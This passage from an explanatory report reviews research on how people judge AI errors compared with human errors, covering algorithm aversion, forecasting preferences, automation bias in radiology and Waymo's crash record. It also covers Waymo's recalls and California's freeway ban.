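| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred AI only when both conditions held, and even then the results varied. The researchers expected the results of 80% of new studies in that situation to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a mild preference for humans. The newest articles in the analysis date from 2022, so it hardly covers the period in which chatbots became common.

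Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21). Responses had become less negative over time, and effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion reported in the literature may come from older technology and artificial tasks.

Both analyses mostly concern general preferences rather than tolerance for errors. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) came closer to testing that tolerance in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*. They recruited people through a British charity for macular disease, which damages eyesight, and 181 of them ranked 13 ways of having an eye scan read. The options varied in who read the scan first, the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the waiting time, and whether a second reader checked the result.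 This separates dislike of AI from dislike of errors, because the human and the AI could have the same error rate.

The error rate and the presence of a checker each accounted for about 34% of the weight in people's rankings, and waiting time for 21%. Whether a human or AI read the scan first accounted for 11%, and on average respondents favoured neither. Strong individual views may have cancelled out, and several patients wrote that AI should not be used at all. About half of those who started the survey did not finish it, so the sample may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. Even so, the result is evidence against a general rule that people demand fewer errors from machines.

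### Making the algorithm the usual method

In most studies of algorithm aversion, the human is the established choice and the algorithm is the new one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, reversed these roles in two experiments with a total of 1,199 participants.

In one experiment, about college admissions, participants read that either human officers or an algorithm had done the job for the past ten years, that 85% of comparable institutions used the same method, and that the system depended on it. They then read about a test in which one of the two methods had to search 100 applications for the 30 students who had failed to graduate. It missed 16 of them. The other experiment had the same design, but the human or algorithm inspected loudspeakers and missed 12 of the 30 faulty ones. In both experiments, participants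 then said which method they would recommend for the future. The table shows how many still recommended the method that had made the errors.

| Task | Usual method | Still recommended the human | Still recommended the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the usual method, the preference for humans disappeared in the first task and reversed in the second. Participants still judged the algorithm's errors to be more serious, but the gap on a scale from 1 to 6 fell from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.69 to 0.23 for loudspeakers. People can apparently judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's and still choose to keep using the machine.

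Participants had a sensible reason to choose this way. They learned how badly one method had done in the test, but not how the other would have done. If a college has relied on human officers for ten years, one can reasonably guess that they do better than an algorithm that misses more than half of the failing students. Replacing an established method also costs money, as Tariq and colleagues acknowledge. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be ordinary caution about giving up a method that seems to work. If so, the apparent prejudice should fade in jobs where AI becomes routine, and a human who makes mistakes there may start to look like the risky option.

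### When a stricter standard is reasonable

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that avoiding an algorithm looks like a mistake when it is known to perform better than a person, but may not be when nobody knows which of the two is better.

People often don't know a machine's true error rate. Suppose a hospital knows from long experience that its radiologists err on 11% of knee X-rays, and a new tool has erred on 8 of 100 test images. The tool's true error rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%, so a cautious manager might want a better test score before switching. The manager would accept the same true error rate from both, but wants stronger evidence about the tool. If the tool still erred on 8% after 10,000 images, the plausible range would shrink to about 7.5% to 8.5%, and the manager would have little reason to require the extra margin. Survey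 respondents may add such a margin without mentioning it, since someone who reads that a self-driving car is safer than 75% of drivers may doubt it.

A machine with the same average error rate as a human can also do more damage when it fails. *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews with women in Sweden about AI in breast screening. The women accepted missed cancers much more readily from radiologists than from AI, because they felt that it is human to make mistakes, and most expected technology in healthcare to make none. No tool could meet that standard, and a screening service that insisted on it would have to reject tools that find more cancers than its doctors do. Two of the women argued, more convincingly, that an AI system's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does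 limited damage. Such correlated failures justify extra caution, including about who checks the AI's work. The eye patients valued an AI checker almost as much as a human one, but a checker built on the same model as the first reader might miss the same things.

A single error can also reveal more about a machine than about a person. According to Lenskjold and colleagues, approved medical algorithms are usually "locked", so they give the same result for the same X-ray every time. A tired radiologist who misreads it might get it right the next morning. People in the 2015 experiments also thought that humans were better at learning from their mistakes. But that belief can't justify their bets, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts and the humans had nothing to learn from.

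Differences in responsibility may also justify a stricter standard for machines. A patient can complain about a doctor, and a medical board can stop that doctor from practising. If an AI company disclaims responsibility and the hospital blames the company, neither has much incentive to prevent the next error. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that resistance to AI is not always irrational and recommends that institutions align authority with responsibility. Demanding a lower error rate is a crude substitute because it leaves the people harmed by the remaining errors with nobody to turn to. Making the company or the hospital answer for errors would help those people and give whoever is responsible a reason to reduce errors.

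In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that cost-effectiveness and speed can justify accepting lower accuracy from medical AI than from humans. Suppose a tool misreads 13% of X-rays but returns results the same day, while a radiologist misreads 11% but has a three-month wait. For a condition that gets worse quickly, many patients would be better off with the tool. A rule that AI must make fewer errors than a radiologist would make those patients wait the three months.

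## How do people react to rare and surprising failures?

Experiments on forecasting have found that people often accept some large errors in return for a better chance of an exact answer. Other experiments have examined what people conclude from a single strange mistake, and whether they notice mistakes when a tool is nearly always right.

### The appeal of a perfect forecast

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each further unit of forecasting error bothered people less than the one before. The gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the gap between being off by 10 and off by 12, according to an article about the studies from Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked.

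This preference can make a worse forecaster look better. Suppose three services predict delivery times, and a customer's annoyance equals the square root of the error in minutes.

| Service | Mean error | Mean annoyance (square root of error) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off by 4 minutes | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Exact half the time, otherwise off by 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 |
| Exact nine times in ten, otherwise off by 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

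The first service is the steadiest and has the smallest mean error, but it annoys this customer the most because it is never exactly right. The third is the customer's favourite, although one in ten of its predictions is wrong by more than an hour and a half. Many statisticians build models to minimise squared error, and they would rank the services in the opposite order.

Dietvorst and Bharti argue that this preference helps explain algorithm aversion. In some of their experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the outcome was harder to predict, even this algorithm was exactly right less often, and participants chose their own forecasts more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that humans are "a little worse on average, but they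 could do anything".

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) added 16 studies. In one, participants imagined predicting how many petals of a flower would have spots and rated how happy they would be with the result on a nine-point scale. Their ratings were 2.3 points lower for a prediction that was off by one petal than for a perfect one, and each additional petal of error lowered them by less than one point.

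In another study, participants watched two models make nine predictions each, then chose one to determine their cash bonus. One model was exactly right six times but missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The other was never exactly right, but its largest miss was 7. The bonus shrank by one cent for each unit of squared error, so choosing the first model paid about $1.01 on average and choosing the second about $1.07. Even so, 87% of the 502 participants chose the first.

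That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first model also had the smaller mean error (2.3 against 3.2). Someone who minded every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. A later study in the series avoided this problem by using two models with the same mean error and the same expected pay. One group could use a model that was always off by one, and another group could use a model that was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Both models did much better than the participants, but only 36% of the first group used the model instead of their own predictions, compared with 51% of the second.

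People will pass up a chance of perfect predictions if the other errors are large enough. When Dietvorst offered a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was perfect twice in ten trials but otherwise off by four or eight, 92% chose the first. The expected pay was again equal. In the cleaner test, where people favoured the variable model, its largest error was only two units, too small to count as tail risk.

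### Why physical harm may be different

A forecasting error and the harm it causes can grow at different rates. A patient may not notice a dose that is 5% too high but could die from one that is ten times too high. Someone might think a forecast off by 12 is barely worse than one off by 10, but still care a great deal whether an accident kills 12 people or 10.

People also have less to gain from taking a chance when safety is at stake. In these experiments, they seem to want the occasional excellent forecast that a variable forecaster offers. Chicago Booth suggests that people may delay adopting self-driving cars because they think a human driver is more likely to make a perfect decision. But passengers already arrive unhurt on almost every trip, which is nearly the best possible result, so greater variability mostly adds ways for the trip to go wrong. The research on dread also suggests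 that people find a risk more alarming when it could kill many at once, rather than becoming less sensitive as the loss grows.

Dietvorst warns that people may not show the same pattern when a prediction has material consequences, because their feelings about those consequences may outweigh their feelings about the error. He also suggests that people may judge errors differently when they set a policy for many predictions. A hospital choosing a tool for 10,000 patients is setting such a policy, and it has more reason than a single user to care about the worst results.

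People seem to react differently in a safety setting. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated AI systems that look for people in images. They rated perfect detection at about 95, systems that missed barely visible people at around 70, and systems that missed easily visible people at 56. The large drop after even an excusable miss fits the idea that people prize perfection, but here it counted against the tool. The further drop suggests that people also care whether a human would have made the same mistake.

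### What one mistake reveals

When a person fails at something easy, that is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at something hard. Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. The strong students fail 1% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while the weak students fail 20% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones. If a randomly chosen student fails an easy problem, the probability that the student is strong drops from 50% to about 5%. If the student fails a hard problem instead, it drops only to about 43%.

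Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI even where it does not work, a habit they call human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a problem that most people could solve as one that few could. Participants nonetheless expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. Seeing it fail an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, and the researchers' estimates imply a difference of about five percentage points between typical cases.

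Projecting human strengths and weaknesses onto AI can lead people to trust it too much as well as too little. In another experiment, humans did better on one set of problems and AI did better on another, so the best policy was to use each where it was stronger. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants chose AI for both sets when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The experiment was small, with 117 participants, but it suggests that a human-like design can encourage this projection.

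Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents useless answers in which it had misunderstood the question. Some misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more natural mistake than advice on baby food. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Very few went on to use it, but the rate was still higher among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes (3.3%, compared with 1.3%).

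The researchers say the second group drew the wrong lesson, because most of the chatbot's answers are very useful. But the parents were judging it from a handful of failures. It is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how a system works to be concerned by a bizarre answer, because it shows that the system can fail in ways they would not have thought to check for.

### Errors with a price on them

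*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks make people less willing to pay for a tool. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

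They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them. The middle column of the table shows what a risk-neutral person would bid if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen.

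| Failures seen | Bid implied by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less when they had seen the tool make more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the implied value fell by 20 cents. Even people who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten bid little more than half the reward. They may have been cautious partly because they doubted their own instructions, which they had to write for the new diagrams.

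Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Easy errors did cause a larger drop in how useful participants said they expected AI to be. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, easy errors also reduced bids when there were five of them, but this result comes only from an exploratory analysis.

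These results conflict less with Dreyfuss and Raux's than they first appear to. If an easy failure lowers the expected chance of success by five percentage points more than a hard one does, it should lower a bid for a $0.50 reward by only 2.5 cents more. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed a difference of 2.5 cents.

The type of error may matter too. Anthis and colleagues point out that both patterns of failure in their study were easy to notice. A user who sees that a tool fails on simple diagrams can draw those by hand and use the tool for the rest. The parents had no such rule for predicting when the chatbot would misread a question. If this explanation is right, people can tolerate strange errors if they know when to expect them. The researchers propose testing the explanation with errors that follow a hidden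 pattern or no pattern. Their lowest error rate was 10%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

### From one answer to the next, and one system to another

Users can test only a tiny fraction of the questions they might ask, so they have to generalise. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

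For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, but they were more likely to change them after a mistake. The researchers trained a statistical model on the responses, and its average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Success could also mislead people. Participants who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a more capable tool worse in practice. In their example, one model can only do arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user may sensibly limit the first to arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the more capable model.

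The researchers then compared eight language models by how well their performance matched what people would expect of them. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally, but last when the scoring reflected a cautious user who would rely on an answer only if at least 99% sure of it. However, scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight models are now old. The result is better evidence that a capable model can be hard to predict than that today's strongest models are the most misleading. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people similarly expected an AI system's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

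Distrust can also spread to systems that had nothing to do with the error. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to AI errors and similar human errors in four experiments. In all four, the AI error made participants doubt other AI systems more than the human error made them doubt other people, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

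Whether it is unfair to distrust one AI system because another failed depends on what the two have in common. If two chatbots run on the same model, their failures are likely to be correlated, so a dangerous answer from one is a good reason to distrust both. A chatbot's mistake is much weaker evidence about a program that reads X-rays. Users who can't tell which products share a model may distrust all of them, and a careful company then loses customers because of another company's carelessness.

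### When people stop checking

Errors can cause distrust only if somebody notices them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people who monitor machines get worse at detecting a signal the rarer it is and the longer they watch. Operators of a highly reliable automated system also check it less as its failure rate drops.

Users may check a tool less as its errors become rarer, which can offset the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a tool makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 documents, and an alert user catches 95 of them, so five get through. A new version makes only ten errors, but the user now checks so rarely that they catch two, so eight get through. If the user had originally caught only 80 of the 100, 20 would have got through, and the new version would still be an improvement. The outcome depends on how good the checking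 was and how far it declines.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly advice can affect experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

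| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information.

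The system was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to rare errors. High error rates are practical for researchers because a radiologist who read 50 scans would probably not see an error that occurred once in 1,000. The monitoring research suggests that radiologists would be even less likely to catch such a rare error than a frequent one, but the mammogram figures do not measure the difference.

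People can miss even frequent errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from an AI system that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of those warned about possible errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. Those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at 20% to 25% on average. The general warning helped, but it is easier to notice that a system sometimes makes errors than to spot which particular answer is wrong.

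The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions that they believed came from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

People can rely too little on automation and still miss its rare errors. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies, so they perform worse than they could. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a user is right 90% of the time, and the user can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong, the user gets the best average result by accepting every answer. But then all the tool's errors get through, including the severe ones.

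Skipping the check can be rational for the user. Tool B, which makes a $5,000 error once in 100,000 queries, has an expected cost of about nine cents per query. A check that caught every error would therefore save the equivalent of about 11 seconds of a worker's time at $30 an hour, and few people can verify a difficult answer that quickly. If the $5,000 loss falls on a customer or patient, the worker has even less reason to check, unless an employer or regulator gives them one.

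In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, and their performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. Their mistakes had no real consequences, so they may have been less careful than a border guard would be. The researchers cite early evidence that people are less likely to follow bad advice if they make their own decision first and see the AI's answer only as a second opinion. But doing the whole task before consulting the tool loses most of the time it was meant to save. An employer could reserve this procedure for decisions where an error would be severe, or for answers the tool marks as doubtful, if it can identify them reliably.

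## What does the record of self-driving cars show?

Few people keep checking a tool that hardly ever fails, so somebody needs to measure its failures before users rely on it. Self-driving cars show how hard that is. Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driverless taxi company Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can compare the crash rates of its cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they have driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses.

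### How many miles a rare failure takes

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can never prove that p is zero, but it can rule out high values. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

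(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule applies to any rare failure. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of fewer than one severe error in 100,000. To support that rate, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 documents and find no severe errors.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

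Even a good car could easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The next table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths and for more common events, all with 95% confidence.

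| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show that the car's rate is no higher, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

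Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are, and 96 deaths take a very long time to accumulate. Most of the companies' evidence is therefore about crashes and injuries. Using it to judge the risk of death means assuming that fatal crashes fall along with less serious ones, which may be wrong if self-driving cars cause deaths in ways that human drivers don't.

### Where the calculation breaks down

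The calculation treats every mile as a repeat of the same trial. But Waymo changes its software and moves into new cities, so some of its miles come from older versions on different roads. Strictly, the count should restart after every important change. Waymo combines all versions because splitting the record would leave too few miles in each part. The combined record is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it cannot rule out a new fault in the latest update.

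Miles driven by cars in the same fleet are not independent. If an update makes every car misread the same road sign, a hundred cars can fail on the same morning. Many miles without a failure on ordinary roads are weak evidence that no such fault exists if the cars rarely passed that sign.

The human benchmark also changes. According to Kalra and Paddock, the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. A self-driving car that was only as safe as human drivers were in 1994 would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013.

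However, the calculation leaves out what engineers already know about a car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car is ten times as safe as human drivers, but think there is a 10% chance that it is twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.4%. That takes far fewer than 275 million miles, but the result depends on whether the engineers' initial 90% was justified.

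### Releasing cars early or waiting

If nobody can prove before release that a car is safe, a regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for comparing the deaths that different release dates would cause or prevent. It compares releasing cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

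RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

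Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term under every set of conditions the researchers tried, and in the short term under nearly all of them.

Much of this result comes from the assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads. In the scenario with early release, the cars are already about 90% safer five years before anyone can buy one in the other scenario. If companies could learn as much from simulations and small test fleets, waiting would do less harm, because a regulator would have no reason to wait until 2040.

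The early policy also requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in mid-2026. At 4 million a week, it would need about 245 years to drive those miles. A regulator would have to rely on less severe crashes instead, and could approve a car that is more dangerous than a human driver.

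Public acceptance is another weak point. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, only 11% of Americans would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed.)

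The two scenarios allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives than early release. If a backlash meant that none of the 1.1 million lives were saved, waiting would save more on average only if the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars, the chance would have to be higher still.

So far, crashes have ended individual companies' programmes but not the industry. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Both companies shut down their programmes, while Waymo kept growing. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and by mid-2026 they were driving that far roughly every ten weeks.

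### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. It estimates the human crash rate from police records for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

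The table shows the results, regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
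| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The exact rate of serious crashes is uncertain because there were so few. If the human figure of 58 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, it is about 79% to 85%. Chance could not plausibly explain either reduction, but these intervals don't account for error in the human baseline.

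A company's analysis of its own safety needs an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did one at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. They read the reports companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, many of which described trivial contacts, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have called the police about. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

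The two analyses give very different absolute numbers. For San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes, put the human rate at 1.27. The reduction for that city is 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in theirs, but the overall reductions are almost identical, at 82% and 81%. The estimated benefit in one city therefore depends on the method, but both analyses find that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

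Both analyses rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies publish little or nothing about theirs, so nobody can say whether their cars are equally safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole drop in injury crashes, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much.

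The human average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones, whereas British and UN rules for automated vehicles refer to a careful and competent driver. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol impairment was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to serious-injury crashes, and drunk drivers covered few miles, removing them would lower the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to about 34. Three crashes would still be about 91% fewer than 34.

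### What the miles can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national figure of 1.09 partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would have had a 33% chance of having none.

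Waymo has since driven over five times as far, a distance in which human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. It does not publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, excluding any for which Waymo could not get a police report.

The conclusion depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal, which is unpublished. If none was, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, half the human rate. With one fatal crash, the bound would be about 1.7, still below the human rate. With two or three, it would be between 2.3 and 2.9, and the record would not show with 95% confidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

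Figures for individual cities are even weaker evidence. In its June 2026 update, Waymo reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and avoided 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence that the software avoids fatal human mistakes, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because they start from crashes that humans caused.

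### Closed freeways and stopped school buses

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had already driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

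The problem returned on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A day later, another tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. This was the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

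Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall concerned closed lanes and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second fault with new software, but it had no permanent fix for the first, so it kept the cars off freeways.

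The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. None involved a collision or injury, so none would count as a crash in Waymo's record, and both analyses of that record exclude freeways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is therefore not evidence that the cars were safe on freeways.

The 11 incidents without a collision also don't show that entering a closed lane is harmless. For so few trials, the exact formula (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05 is better than 3/n, and it gives a 95% upper bound of 24% on the chance that such an incident ends in a collision. Even that bound assumes the incidents were independent, and the three cars that entered the same closure may not have been. Road workers on foot could be hit, so California had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

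The school bus problem raises doubts about the repairs. After Waymo cars passed stopped buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, the company issued a software recall in December 2025. Its recall filing listed no collisions. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software on every car.

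A careful driver would rarely pass a stopped school bus or drive into a work zone, and the danger from a driver who did would usually be limited to one car. A fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet, so these failures are correlated. The company can also correct every car at once, if the correction works.

California's restriction kept the cars off the roads where they had failed and left them on the surface streets where they have a strong record. Officials could do this because the failures followed a pattern they could describe. Some passengers will take human-driven cars on freeways instead, and nobody can yet say whether that makes their trips more or less dangerous, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison.

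### Does bad human driving make people prefer AI?

A good crash record might win more support from people who think human drivers are getting worse. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans said people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier, and 78% called phone use at the wheel a major local problem.

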